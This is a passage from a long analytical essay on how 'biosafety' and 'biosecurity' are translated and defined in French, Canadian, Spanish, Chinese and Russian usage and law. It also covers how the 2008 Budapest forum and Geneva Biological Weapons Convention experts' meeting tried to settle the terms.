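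The English version uses "biosecurity", the French "biosécurité" and the Italian "biosicurezza". The German version uses "Schutz vor biologischen Gefahren" (protection against biological dangers), though German farmers still say "Biosicherheit". The definition excludes a germ attack on a city, which the German statutory phrase alone sounds broad enough to cover. Pig farmers have the same duties in Bavaria as in Brittany.

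All language versions of an EU law have equal force, and when they conflict, the Court of Justice compares them and considers the law's purpose. A translator can't resolve such differences by matching words. Like the German phrase in the Animal Health Law, Swedish "bioskydd" and Italian "bioprotezione" are built on words for protection, but the German phrase is about livestock disease, while Andersson and colleagues list the Swedish and Italian terms for the laboratory sense.

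In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, in which "biosecurity" mainly means preventing the misuse of biotechnology, for instance by checking orders for synthetic DNA. The English version of EU law would then use the same word for disinfecting boots in one act and screening customers in another. Neither of the established German terms suits the newer meaning well. "Schutz vor biologischen Gefahren" is already legally defined in terms of animal disease, and "Biosicherheit" also covers accidents. French has a similar problem because the Animal Health Law already uses "biosécurité" for farms.

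## French biosécurité and biosûreté

In a French-speaking laboratory, "biosécurité" usually means biosafety and "biosûreté" means biosecurity. This makes "biosécurité" a false friend for English speakers, because it looks like "biosecurity". On a French poultry farm, however, "biosécurité" does mean biosecurity.

Training slides from the institute IFRISSE use biosécurité and biosûreté in a French version of the mnemonic about germs and people. But they define biosûreté as "mesures de sécurité" against loss, theft and misuse, so the definition contains the root of biosécurité.

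### Sécurité and sûreté

Both "sécurité" and "sûreté" come from the Latin "securitas". The English word "safety" comes from the Latin "salvus", so etymology doesn't match it with either French word. In everyday French, "sécurité" covers both safety and security, much like German "Sicherheit". A "ceinture de sécurité" is a seat belt, and the "Conseil de sécurité" is the UN Security Council. "Sûreté" is less common and often concerns crime or the law. Quebec's provincial police force is the Sûreté du Québec, and the "sûreté" in the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 is mainly protection from arbitrary arrest.

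Some industries have turned the two words into technical terms. In aviation, "sécurité" means preventing crashes and "sûreté" means keeping bombs and weapons off aircraft. Shipping companies and most laboratories distinguish the words in the same way.

The nuclear industry uses "sûreté" and "sécurité" the other way round. "Sûreté nucléaire" is nuclear safety, which includes preventing reactor accidents, whereas preventing accidental leaks from a virus laboratory is a matter of biosécurité. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses "sécurité nucléaire" in its French documents for protection against theft and sabotage. The French Environmental Code gives that phrase a broader meaning, which includes sûreté nucléaire, protection from radiation, the prevention of malicious acts, and civil protection after an accident.

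Nils Braun, who analyses biological and chemical threats for the French prime minister's defence and security secretariat, uses both conventions in one article in *Revue des enjeux de sûreté, de sécurité et de dualité* (Braun, 2025). He assigns laboratory leaks and accidental infections to biosécurité, and malicious acts such as the theft of strains to biosûreté. When he describes how experts learned from Chernobyl and Fukushima, he follows nuclear usage and writes of "normes de sûreté". But when he gives the end of pipetting by mouth as an example of progress, he also calls rules against laboratory accidents "règles de sûreté", although his own definitions place them under biosécurité.

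Later he writes that sûreté in biology has gradually caught up with the nuclear field. He is discussing malicious use there, so he probably means guards and access controls, but a nuclear engineer could easily read "sûreté" as accident prevention.

The confusion has limited consequences for French laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs, because one set of rules covers both subjects. A 2004 law on listed microbes and toxins requires containment measures, individual authorisation for anyone with access, and constant monitoring of stocks. Laboratories must report accidents immediately. According to Braun, inspectors from the French medicines agency check compliance.

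The French microbiology society's laboratory manual (SFM, 2019) also covers both biosécurité and biosûreté. It has chapters on waste, transport and emergencies, followed by a separate one on "Sûreté Biologique".

### Biosécurité on the farm

Bird flu broke out on farms in south-western France in late 2015. In February 2016 the agriculture ministry issued an order on "mesures de biosécurité" for poultry and other captive birds, and a broader one replaced it in 2021. Commercial keepers must have a written "plan de biosécurité". People enter a poultry house through a "sas sanitaire", a small room with a clean side and a dirty side where they change their boots and outer clothes.

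These rules belong to the farm and border sense, so the right English word is "biosecurity". "Biosafety" would wrongly suggest that they are laboratory rules.

Social scientists who study animal disease also translate *biosécurité* as "biosecurity". *Ce que fait la biosécurité à la surveillance des animaux* (Fortané and Keck, 2015) has the English title "How biosecurity reframes animal surveillance".

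French speakers can use "biosécurité" for precautions in both laboratories and farms, as long as the precautions aren't directed at an attacker. For example, a vet might spend a year in a bird flu laboratory and then take a job visiting duck farms. In both places she changes her clothes and disinfects her equipment, and her French colleagues can call all of this "biosécurité". English divides the terms differently, so her translator needs "biosafety" for the laboratory job and "biosecurity" for the farm job.

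The British report on "potential breaches of biosecurity" at Pirbright would therefore be easy to translate into French. "Biosécurité" covers both a virus leaking from a laboratory drain and a disease spreading among cattle, so the translator wouldn't need to know which one the title referred to. Braun discusses the Pirbright leak under biosécurité. A translator who knew only the laboratory rule might write "biosûreté" instead, and French readers would expect a report about a theft.

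### Canada in two languages

Canadian federal statutes exist in English and French, and both versions have equal authority. The government also publishes its laboratory guidance in both languages, so officials regularly have to choose French words for "biosafety" and "biosecurity".

The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Canadian Biosafety Standard, Third Edition* (2022) contains the national requirements for places that handle regulated pathogens and toxins. Its French title is *Norme canadienne sur la biosécurité, troisième édition* (2022). The English and French glossaries match almost phrase for phrase. They define "biosafety" and "biosécurité" as containment against accidents, and "biosecurity" and "biosûreté" in terms close to WHO's 2006 list of events.

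This choice predates 2022. The French title of Canada's 2004 *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines*, as given in the preface, also uses "biosécurité" for "biosafety".

The *Biosecurity Addendum to the Canadian Biosafety Standard, Third Edition* took effect on 5 January 2026 for licences covering pathogens in the highest risk group, among others. In French it is the *Addenda de biosûreté* to the *Norme canadienne sur la biosécurité*. Here *biosûreté* means biosecurity and *biosécurité* means biosafety, so someone who translated the French title by resemblance would swap the two terms.

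Some longer terms in the standard don't follow the rule. A "biological safety officer" is an "agent de la sécurité biologique", though the officer also oversees biosecurity. A "security sensitive biological agent", meaning a germ or toxin that someone could use as a weapon, is an "agent biologique à cote de sécurité élevée". "Sécurité" translates "safety" in the officer's title and "security" in the name of the agent. The French definition of these agents does follow the rule, as it mentions a higher risk to "biosûreté".

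The English and French titles of Canada's main law on the subject, the 2009 *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act*, are harder to match. The full English title is "An Act to promote safety and security with respect to human pathogens and toxins", but the French title uses only "sûreté" for "safety and security". Here "sûreté" must cover both accidents and theft, although in its laboratory meaning it would cover only theft.

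The French wording differs elsewhere in the bill and the Act. The bill's French summary mentions protecting "la santé et la sécurité publiques", while the English purpose clause refers to "the health and safety of the public". English "safety" thus corresponds to part of "sûreté" in the title and to "sécurité" in the summary. In the Government of Canada's current text of the Act, the French term for "security clearance" is "habilitation de sécurité".

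When Canadian courts interpret a bilingual law, they look for a meaning that both versions share. A laboratory operator would therefore be unlikely to succeed in arguing from the French title that the Act ignored accidents. But a judge interpreting a private contract written only in French would have no English version to consult.

Even the French name of the programme that enforces the Act varies. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Biosecurity Program Annual Report* (2018) calls it the "Biosecurity Program", and the agency's French report calls it the "Programme de biosûreté". But the French text of a Government of Canada (2019) audit uses "programme de biosécurité" for the national authority on both biosûreté and biosécurité. The auditors may have wanted an umbrella term, or someone may have translated "biosecurity" as the French word it most resembles.

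The Canadian Food Inspection Agency, which helps enforce the laboratory standard, also publishes biosecurity standards for farms. Its *National Avian On-Farm Biosecurity Standard* is titled *Norme nationale de biosécurité pour les fermes avicoles* in French. The agency therefore uses "biosécurité" for both laboratory biosafety and poultry farm biosecurity.

The agency's farm definition appears in *La biosécurité dans l'agriculture animale canadienne*, from the AHW Council, a Canadian livestock health body. It covers practices that minimise pathogens and pests in animal and plant populations, including keeping disease out ("bio-exclusion"), limiting its spread within a population ("biogestion") and stopping it from spreading further ("bioconfinement"). In the laboratory standard, "bioconfinement" is another name for containment, which also protects the staff. On a farm, bioconfinement could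 succeed even if the farmer caught the disease himself, provided he sold no sick animals.

The Public Health Agency of Canada now has a central glossary to make the terms in its guidelines more consistent. The agency warns readers not to use it to interpret the laboratory standard, which keeps its own definitions. Farm standards come from a different agency, so even a central laboratory glossary would not remove the double meaning of "biosécurité".

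### Why the sources disagree

Alain-Jacques Valleron, of the French Academy of Sciences, writes in *Biosécurité et surveillance épidémiologique* (2024) that "biosécurité" in French usage covers both what English speakers call "biosafety" and what they call "biosecurity". He does not follow the Canadian rule and, like the German Ethics Council, uses the English words when he needs to separate the two meanings. His example is the label on a shipment of smallpox samples, which creates the same conflict as a warning sign on a laboratory door. He excludes natural epidemics from both meanings.

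Valleron writes that French has a single word for the two ideas, and he never uses "biosûreté". His article appeared in *Comptes Rendus Biologies*, the academy's biology journal. A year later the same journal published an article in which Braun writes that French has two words for them.

The thesaurus of EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, gives "biosécurité" as the French for "biosafety". The main sources compare as follows.

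| Source | French for biosafety | French for biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Rappert, 2009 | One word for both | One word for both |
| Andersson and colleagues, 2013 | Sécurité biologique | Sûreté biologique or biosécurité |
| Public Health Agency of Canada, 2022 | Biosécurité | Biosûreté |
| Valleron, 2024 | Biosécurité | Biosécurité |
| Braun, 2025 | Biosécurité | Biosûreté |
| EU-OSHA | Biosécurité | Not part of the entry |

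For laboratories today, the Canadian agency and Braun give the most useful answer. EU-OSHA's entry matches theirs, but its definition is about containing pathogens, which shows that it is meant for laboratories, so it would be a poor guide to what the term means in an order on poultry.

Rappert's statement was a fair warning to English speakers in 2009, and it still applies to writers such as Valleron. But it was probably too simple as a general rule, even in 2009. By 2013 "sûreté biologique" was familiar enough for Andersson and colleagues to list it, so the phrase was probably already in use when Rappert wrote.

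Andersson and colleagues list "biosécurité" under the prevention of intentional acts, and the word does have that meaning in French security policy. France's Conseil national consultatif pour la biosécurité, a council of scientists and officials, works on biological risks, especially research that others could misuse. Valleron says that the council's definition of biosécurité concerns the risks from biological and chemical weapons. The council's name is also close to a word-for-word translation of the name of the American board for biosecurity, though that alone doesn't prove that the founders copied it.

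Braun traces the council to a 2008 book by Patrice Binder, Patrick Berche and Henri Korn, *Les menaces biologiques*, whose subtitle also contains "biosécurité". In his scheme, risky dual-use research is a third category, separate from both biosécurité and biosûreté, so by his definitions the council is misnamed.

The field of a French text is a better guide to the meaning of "biosécurité" than its date. On farms, the word means biosecurity, and in laboratory rules it normally means biosafety. In a document about terrorism or dual-use research, a translator has to work out the meaning from context. "Biosûreté" is easier to translate correctly because it nearly always refers to deliberate harm or to the loss and theft of materials.

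WHO's main laboratory manual, the *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, is titled *Manuel de sécurité biologique en laboratoire, quatrième édition* (2022) in French, with "sécurité biologique" instead of the single word "biosécurité". The matching phrase for biosecurity is "sûreté biologique". Course notes from the Université de Jijel's *Risques biologiques*, in Algeria, use both phrases and add that sûreté biologique depends on good everyday sécurité biologique. In the French version of its laboratory chapter, the World Organisation for Animal Health asks managers to ensure both "la sécurité et la sûreté" of biological material.

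These longer phrases suit laboratory documents because farmers seldom use them. A nuclear engineer, however, would still expect "sûreté" to be about accidents. The short words also remain in use; Braun, for example, calls WHO's manual a "guide de biosécurité".

French translators used neither "biosécurité" nor "biosûreté" in the title of the Cartagena Protocol, which covers genetically modified organisms. They translated "biosafety" as "la prévention des risques biotechnologiques" (the prevention of biotechnological risks), which is longer but much harder to misunderstand. InforMEA, a UN website about environmental treaties, is less clear. It gives "biosécurité" a laboratory definition but also uses the word to tag parts of the Protocol.

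### Spanish bioseguridad

Spanish speakers use "bioseguridad" even more broadly. EU-OSHA's thesaurus uses it to translate "biosafety", while the Spanish title of Fortané and Keck's article uses it for farm biosecurity. In 2020 Colombia's government also used "protocolos de bioseguridad" for its COVID-19 rules on masks and distancing in shops. Some specialists have proposed "bioprotección" or "biocustodia" for laboratory biosecurity, leaving "bioseguridad" to mean biosafety. "Bioprotección" resembles the Italian term, but food scientists already use it for preserving food with harmless microbes. "Biocustodia", from the word for safekeeping, fits the secure storage of samples better than the control of dangerous methods in published papers. Neither has displaced "bioseguridad", so a translator who finds that word alone still has to work out whether it refers to preventing accidents, theft or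 livestock disease.

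## China's Biosecurity Law and the word anquan

The Chinese word "anquan" (安全), like German "Sicherheit", means both safety and security. "Shengwu" means living things or biology, and translators can render "shengwu anquan" (生物安全) as either "biosafety" or "biosecurity". China's 2020 national law of that name covers far more than New Zealand's or Australia's biosecurity laws.

### What the law covers

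China's legislature adopted the Biosecurity Law on 17 October 2020, and it took effect on 15 April 2021. Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国生物安全法* (2020) defines shengwu anquan as a condition in which the state can effectively prevent and respond to threats from dangerous biological agents and related factors; biotechnology can develop in a steady and healthy way; people's lives and health, and ecosystems, are relatively free from danger and threats; and the country has the capacity in the biological field to maintain national security and sustainable development.

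This definition was simplified after some legislators and members of the public complained that the version in an earlier draft was abstract and academic.

The definition does not mention intent, and it includes the healthy growth of biotechnology in the meaning of shengwu anquan. The National People's Congress' English translation, *Order of the President of the People's Republic of China* (2020), omits "relatively", so taken literally it describes a country where nothing threatens anyone's health, which no country could achieve.

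Article 2 then lists the activities that the law covers.

| Activity | Closest sense of "biosecurity" | What that sense leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling major outbreaks of human, animal and plant disease | All-causes; also farm and border, for animals and plants | Little |
| Researching, developing and applying biotechnology | National-security, where someone could misuse the results | Accidents and side effects, including those of modified organisms |
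| Managing laboratories that handle pathogens | Laboratory | Containment, which is laboratory biosafety |
| Managing human genetic resources and biological resources | None fits well | Most of it |
| Preventing invasions by alien species and protecting biodiversity | Farm and border | Conservation that has nothing to do with pests |
| Responding to drug-resistant microbes | All-causes, loosely | The slow, everyday part of the problem |
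| Preventing bioterrorism and defending against biological weapons | National-security | Nothing |
| Other activities related to shengwu anquan | Any | Depends on the activity |

The chapter on laboratories is mostly about biosafety. It requires laboratories to treat their waste, stop experimental animals escaping and keep used animals off the market. But Article 49 requires security measures, and puts the security of high-containment laboratories under police supervision. These laboratories must strictly guard against dangerous microbes leaking, going missing or being stolen. This requirement would cover both a leak from a cracked drain, as at Pirbright, and the theft of a vial by an employee.

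Genetic resources are the hardest item to match with any English meaning of "biosecurity". The law defines human genetic resources as tissues and cells that contain human genetic material, together with data derived from them. It claims national sovereignty over China's human genetic resources, which foreign organisations may not collect or store in China or send abroad. If a foreign company took blood samples from healthy villagers for a study of longevity, it could be fined up to 10 million yuan, or more if it had made over 1 million yuan from them, even though nobody had caught a disease or planned an attack. WHO's 2006 concept of "valuable biological materials" is the closest match because it included materials worth guarding for economic reasons, but WHO meant materials kept in laboratories, not the genetic resources of a whole population.

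Motive matters mainly in the definition of bioterrorism, which covers only the deliberate use of microbes or toxins for a political goal. Someone who infected a rival's pigs for money would therefore not be a bioterrorist under the law, though the outbreak would still be a matter of shengwu anquan.

The legislature amended the law in April 2024, mainly to move responsibility for human genetic resources from the science ministry to the health authorities. The amendment did not change the law's scope. NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*, a page on a website that follows the legislature, listed no further amendment as of August 2025.

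### Anbao

Chinese has a term for biosecurity in the laboratory sense, "shengwu anbao" (生物安保), that distinguishes it from biosafety. "Anbao" (安保) is short for "anquan baowei", which roughly means guarding something to keep it secure, and is an ordinary word for the security staff and checks at a big event. The term "shengwu anbao" is fairly new. In a 2007 essay, *Efforts to Strengthen Biosafety and Biosecurity in China*, Wang wrote that until fairly recently Chinese had used one term for both biosafety and biosecurity. She worked on arms control at China's foreign ministry but was giving her own views.

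A year later the Chinese government used both terms in the title of an official working paper, *中国关于生物安全与生物安保的工作文件* (2008), for a meeting of experts on the Biological Weapons Convention. In the Chinese text, shengwu anquan under the Convention mainly means physical protection, such as preventing accidental leaks of pathogens and protecting the people who work with them. Shengwu anbao means systems for protecting biological materials, to stop people from acquiring, keeping, using or transporting pathogens without authorisation, releasing them deliberately, or engaging in bioterrorism.

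The unofficial English translation attached to the paper calls these "biosafety" and "biosecurity". It matches the Chinese text on the main distinction but differs in two details. The Chinese describes the concepts as partly overlapping and partly distinct, while the English calls them "related but different". The English also connects biosafety with "the obligation under the Convention" to take protective measures, where the Chinese mentions only the Convention's framework. A diplomat who read the English could conclude that China thought the treaty already obliged states to prevent laboratory accidents. The treaty explicitly requires safety precautions only when states destroy biological weapons or convert them to peaceful use.

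After confining shengwu anquan to accidents, the paper soon went back to using it for the whole subject, and the translator had to guess what it meant each time. Strengthening shengwu anquan around the world became strengthening "biosafety and biosecurity". Staff training in shengwu anquan became training in "biosecurity knowledge", while laboratory shengwu anquan stayed "laboratory biosafety". These are mostly sensible guesses, but a reader of the English can't tell that all three phrases translate the same Chinese term.

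Scientists were less familiar with the new word than diplomats were. For *The Importance of China as a Biosecurity Actor*, Barr (2009) interviewed researchers and officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Many did not know "shengwu anbao", and their guesses about it varied widely. People who did use it often meant safety. Barr also looked at a 141-page booklet that hospital laboratories in Beijing received shortly before the 2008 Olympics. It was entirely about shengwu anquan and disease control, and never mentioned anbao.

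Wang and Barr both explain the terms "biosafety" and "biosecurity" to English readers, but Wang treats disease control as part of an expanded idea of biosafety, while Barr includes the containment of outbreaks in biosecurity.

Reference works now distinguish biosafety from biosecurity in Chinese. *病原微生物实验室生物安全词汇*, a glossary for people who work with pathogens, translates biosafety as "shengwu anquan" and biosecurity as "shengwu anbao". But it also uses "anquan" to translate "biorisk management system", although "biorisk" covers both biosafety and biosecurity. InforMEA uses a third term, "shengwu baozhang" (生物保障), for biosecurity, and its definition concerns the malicious use of pathogens.

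### A broad word or a broad policy

The law does not use "shengwu anbao", although the government had defined the term at a UN meeting 12 years earlier. One explanation, given by Haynes (2021) in *China's New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities*, is that Chinese scientists understand anbao as a subcategory of anquan rather than a separate subject, and use the terms interchangeably. He writes that the law reflects this, and calls the result a "slightly less-evolved academic framework" for regulating biological hazards.

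Barr's interviews support Haynes's account of how scientists used the words. The judgement about evolution is unfair, since the FAO, Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the US National Academies have all used "biosecurity" in English for things other than deliberate harm. The lack of a word also doesn't show that the drafters lacked the idea, since Article 49 covers guarding laboratories against thieves, using "anquan baowei", the long form of "anbao".

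The other explanation is that the law's scope came from Communist Party policy. Reports that the National People's Congress published with the law support this. Gao Hucheng, who chaired the committee that wrote the first draft, told legislators in October 2019 that the committee had set the scope according to the central leadership's policies on shengwu anquan. He described the law as a way of turning the Party's position into the will of the state. The topics he listed were nearly the same as those in the final law.

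The policy behind the Biosecurity Law is the "holistic national security concept", which Xi Jinping introduced in April 2014. It extends national security well beyond armies and borders. Xi named 11 fields, including culture, ecology and natural resources, but not biology. In a speech on 14 February 2020, which Sichuan University reprinted from a Party journal, he called for bringing shengwu anquan into the national security system and passing the law quickly. In April 2020 the drafters reported that they had added a clause making shengwu anquan an important part of national security, and cited Xi's remarks as the reason.

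The definition also reflects national security policy. Its phrase about being relatively free from danger and threats closely follows the definition of national security in China's 2015 National Security Law. A definition meant only to merge laboratory biosafety with laboratory biosecurity would not have needed that phrase.

COVID-19 only partly explains the law's scope. *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* credits the pandemic with a change of philosophy that required an overarching law, but the drafters had presented a draft covering epidemics, laboratories, genetic resources and biological weapons two months before anyone reported the disease. According to Haynes, the birth of gene-edited babies in China in 2018 had already made the law more urgent. The pandemic sped up the work and led the drafters to strengthen the rules on monitoring and reporting outbreaks.

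Officials had also worried about natural disease for years before biology became part of national security policy. A microbiologist told Barr that SARS had been as important to China as the September 11 attacks were to the United States. Another scientist said, half joking, that America had many enemies and China did not. People with these priorities were unlikely to write a law mainly about terrorists, whatever words their language gave them.

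The established use of "shengwu anquan" for genetically modified organisms, as in the Chinese title of the Cartagena Protocol, was another influence. *Promoting biotechnology applications in China through effective biosafety education and communication* describes the law as a large expansion of that meaning. CGTN (2021), a Chinese state broadcaster, quoted an expert named Qin as saying that the law combined traditional concerns about modified organisms with newer ones about bioterrorism and biological weapons. Gao explained that the draft dealt only briefly with invasive species because it focused on biotechnology, which fits this history.

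There is stronger evidence that the law is broad because of policy than because "anquan" is ambiguous. The evidence for policy comes from the people who wrote the law, and policy also explains why it covers blood samples and drug-resistant bacteria, which the ambiguity gave drafters no reason to include. Australia's Biosecurity Act and Britain's Biological Security Strategy are also broad, although English has separate words for safety and security.

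The Chinese language probably made the policy easier to express. "National security" is "guojia anquan", so the clause that makes shengwu anquan part of guojia anquan repeats the same noun and sounds almost self-evident. The English version, "biosafety is an important part of national security", needs more of an argument because "safety" and "security" are different words.

### Biosafety Law or Biosecurity Law

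The legislature's English translation is titled "Biosecurity Law", and state media followed it. Six days after the vote, China Daily featured the phrase as its word of the day in *每日一词∣生物安全法 Biosecurity Law* (2020). Pandora Report's *Assessing China’s New Biosafety Law* (2021) uses "biosafety" instead, and *China's evolving biosafety/biosecurity legislations* (Cao, 2021) uses both, in the form "Biosafety/Biosecurity Law".

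JURIST's *New China biosafety law seeks to prevent infectious disease spread* (2020) uses "biosafety" for the law and "biosecurity" for the risks the law is meant to control. It also mentions a "central national safety leadership agency", which mistranslates "anquan" as "safety" instead of "security". This body is the Party's national security leadership, which is far more powerful than the translated name suggests.

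The National People's Congress' *Biosafety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), a machine translation on a US government website, calls the statute the "Biosafety Law" in its title but the "Biosecurity Law" in its note on the 2024 amendment. Searching the document for only one of these names would miss some of the references.

Someone who saw "Biosafety Law" in a list of statutes would probably expect rules on laboratory containment or modified crops, and would be surprised by the chapter on biological weapons. "Biosecurity Law" would suggest bioterrorism to an American official and pests such as fruit flies to a New Zealander. The law covers both and much else, including rules on exporting blood samples that neither title would lead a drug company to check.

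"Biosecurity" is the better choice for the title, because the law explicitly places its subject within national security and the broad sense of the word, which covers harm from any cause, fits most of what the law lists. It works less well as the translation throughout. The legislature's English version calls the fifth chapter "Biosecurity of Pathogenic Microorganism Laboratories", which suggests physical security, though most of the chapter concerns containment. The machine translation uses "Biosafety" there, which is closer to the contents.

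### Russia's law of 2020

Russian "bezopasnost" has the same double meaning as "anquan". In December 2020, two months after China, Russia adopted a federal law on "biologicheskaya bezopasnost". It defines this as a state in which the population and the environment are protected from dangerous biological factors and the remaining risk is acceptable. Like the Chinese law, it covers epidemics, drug resistance, accidents and terrorism together. English writers usually call it a law on "biological safety", which obscures its coverage of terrorism. It would be a "biosecurity" law under InforMEA's glossary, which translates "biosecurity" as "biologicheskaya bezopasnost" and "biosafety" as the shorter "biobezopasnost". But the short form is a contraction of the long one, so a Russian reader would have little reason to expect a different meaning.

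## Budapest and Geneva, 2008: two attempts to settle the word

In 2008 two international meetings addressed the confusion over "biosecurity". In Budapest, a group of specialists preferred to abandon the word and refused to set up a committee to define it. In Geneva that August, experts from member states of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) worked towards a narrow definition for use under the treaty.

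### Budapest

The Second International Forum on Biosecurity met in Budapest from 30 March to 2 April 2008. The US National Academies organised it with the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, the InterAcademy Panel (a worldwide network of science academies) and other bodies. The first forum had met in Como, Italy, in 2005. According to Rappert, the Budapest forum attracted leaders of professional bodies, working scientists and security analysts. Some had attended the workshop for scientists in Kampala a few weeks earlier.

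One of the forum's three breakout groups discussed how to promote a "culture of responsibility" in research. Someone proposed a high-level international working group to clarify what "biosecurity" meant. The participants agreed that there was a problem, since people used the word differently around the world and even at the forum itself. But they firmly rejected the committee and said they would rather stop using the word. They agreed to talk instead about minimising the natural, accidental and deliberate spread of disease. (Rappert's text has "national", almost certainly a misprint for "natural".)

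The new phrase means much the same as the all-causes sense of "biosecurity", so the group gave up the word but kept its broadest meaning. The phrase is clearer because it lists the three causes. However, it describes theft less well, since a stolen vial that nobody opens doesn't spread disease, and it would be a clumsy name for a forum.

The forum's final report still used "biosecurity" frequently. Rappert doesn't explain why, but the breakout group was only one of three, and the word was already in the forum's title. The InterAcademy Panel also had a working group on biosecurity, and more than 70 academies had signed its "Statement on Biosecurity". It would have been hard to name the report's subject without using the word.

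Later in the forum, someone suggested to Rappert that the proposed committee was meant to settle the definition, but at least as much to give newcomers, particularly those from outside the West, a place to raise their concerns. This is one person's view of other people's motives, but it is plausible. A committee can give its members a say even if they never agree on a definition, so rejecting it may also have denied newcomers that opportunity.

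### Geneva

The experts who met in Geneva from 18 to 22 August could not easily drop the word, because it was on their agenda. The treaty's members hold a review conference about every five years. The 2006 conference had chosen measures to improve "biosafety and biosecurity" as one of two topics for 2008, and asked members to promote a common understanding of them. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 96 member states took part. UN Geneva's *Biological Weapons Convention Expert Meeting Concludes* (2008) puts attendance at almost 500, including more than 180 scientists and other experts.

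The treaty's secretariat had prepared a background paper, which the United Nations (2008) also published in French. The paper explained that the meaning of biosecurity had developed separately in different settings. Under the Convention, it usually meant securing and overseeing pathogens, toxins and related resources. The French version calls this "sûreté".

The session on concepts began on Tuesday morning, and so many people asked to speak that it soon fell behind schedule. *Bringing Biologists on Board* (McLaughlin, 2008) reports that the discussion took almost an entire day. Of the 49 statements and presentations on biosafety and biosecurity, 29 came under this heading. McLaughlin worked for the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a network of campaigning groups, and drew heavily on its daily bulletins. One bulletin, in *The 2008 Meeting of Experts* (BWPP, 2008), attributed the difficulty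 of defining the two terms partly to languages that have one word for both.

Many speakers weren't trying to define biosecurity. A leaked American diplomatic cable, US Mission Geneva's *Detailed Read-Out of Experts Group Meeting on Biosafety, Biosecurity and Professional Responsibility* (2008), describes their topics. Canada presented a bill that would require security clearances for staff in high-containment laboratories. The UN's environment programme discussed the Cartagena Protocol and modified organisms, and Cuba mentioned exotic species. Nigeria argued that it needed biosecurity because it had many indigenous pathogens. Britain gave a paper on the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak, apparently for the first time at an international meeting. China had submitted the working paper that distinguished shengwu anquan from shengwu anbao.

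Australia's delegation defined biosecurity as measures against the deliberate use of biological agents to cause harm, and repeated the mnemonic about germs and people. Australia's Biosecurity Act of 2015 uses the word far more broadly.

### The chair's definitions

The chair, Georgi Avramchev, an ambassador from what is now North Macedonia, included working definitions in a paper he sent to member states in October. He defined biosafety as the principles, technologies, practices and measures that prevent accidental release of biological agents and toxins, or unintentional exposure to them, and that protect people and the environment if prevention fails. Biosecurity meant protecting, controlling and accounting for agents and toxins to prevent unauthorised access, retention, loss, theft, misuse, transfer, diversion or intentional release.

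The second definition closely follows WHO's 2006 definition of laboratory biosecurity. Avramchev dropped "valuable" and "within laboratories" and added "retention" and "transfer", both of which the treaty restricts. As a result, the definition clearly covers a vial sent by post, and it no longer covers a brewer's yeast just because the yeast is worth money.

The WHO definition that Avramchev adapted came partly from an earlier round of the same diplomacy. According to *Efforts to Promote Global Biosecurity and Pathogen Security Standards* (2008), a US working paper for the meeting, there were no standards for "pathogen security" before the treaty's experts began to discuss the subject, so the United States paid WHO in 2004 to develop guidance in support of the treaty's work. The similarity between the two definitions is therefore weak evidence that health officials and arms controllers had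 reached the same meaning independently.

Avramchev's definition of biosecurity leaves out several things that others call biosecurity. Some of them came up elsewhere in the treaty's programme of meetings.

| Left out | Example | Where the treaty's members dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Farms | Hens catching flu from wild ducks | In part, at the 2009 meetings on disease surveillance and containment |
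| Borders | A fruit fly in a traveller's mango | No topic of its own |
| Natural outbreaks | SARS spreading between cities | The 2009 meetings |
| Published knowledge | The mousepox paper | The other topic of 2008, which included oversight of science |

Avramchev's definition covers agents that harm animals as well as people, so someone who steals foot-and-mouth virus to infect a neighbour's cattle has breached biosecurity. But a farmer who lends visitors clean boots is not practising biosecurity in this sense. The Pirbright leak that Britain described was a failure of biosafety under the Geneva definitions.

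### Why a narrow definition worked in Geneva

The treaty bans biological weapons, so the delegates already shared the practical question of how to keep dangerous agents away from people who would use them as weapons. They could answer it without deciding whether "biosecurity" also covers the work of a customs officer or a poultry farmer.

The agenda also made it easier to define biosecurity narrowly, because it treated oversight of science as a separate topic. The United States presented its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity under that topic. Risky publications came under it too, so nobody had to broaden the definition of biosecurity to cover them. BWPP noted that the two topics overlapped substantially, so the division was partly a matter of convenience.

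Delegates could accept the narrow meaning under the treaty and keep using another at home. When member states returned to the definitions in December, someone suggested that a common understanding need not be "one size fits all", according to BWPP's *The 2008 Meeting of States Parties* (2008). Delegates also risked little by agreeing, because nothing the meetings produced would bind anyone.

The Budapest group lacked these advantages. Its proposed committee would have had to clarify the word for scientists everywhere, without a treaty to set the purpose or a separate agenda item for anything that didn't fit.

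The two meetings also differed in what they offered newcomers. Avramchev told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that 53 per cent of the states at the August meeting were developing countries, up from 51 per cent in 2007. Their delegations gave 20 detailed presentations, more than twice as many as the year before. To that extent, Geneva gave newcomers the say that the Budapest committee may have been meant to give them. But their say did not extend to the definition of biosecurity. Nigeria reminded delegates of the amount of naturally occurring infectious disease in its region, and in December South Africa added that natural disease and accidental exposure had so far been greater risks than deliberate exposure. Avramchev's definition includes neither natural disease nor accidental exposure.

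### What became of the Geneva definitions

The treaty's members met again from 1 to 5 December 2008. They debated the definitions on the second day behind closed doors, although the August sessions had been open. The chair cancelled that afternoon's session because only the United States had asked to speak.

Accounts of the result differ in emphasis. UN Geneva's *Refinement, Structure and Focus* (2008) reported that the meeting had "agreed a common understanding" of both terms in the context of the Convention, and UNODA records that members adopted the final report by consensus. But BWPP observed that the drafters had worded the report so that nobody could read any of it as a decision or recommendation. Iran had reminded the meeting that it would not agree to either, and the United States was among the countries that read the mandate the same way. Members therefore accepted the definitions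 as a description of what they meant by the terms, without committing to act on them.

The wording also seems to have changed between October and December. Burns, Byers and colleagues (2011), in *Biosafety professionals as stakeholders in the BTWC*, quote definitions "in the context of the BTWC", another abbreviation for the treaty. These are probably the December versions. The definition of biosafety no longer includes protecting people and the environment after a release. The definition of biosecurity adds "related resources" to agents and toxins. That phrase is undefined and might cover specialised equipment or even documents.

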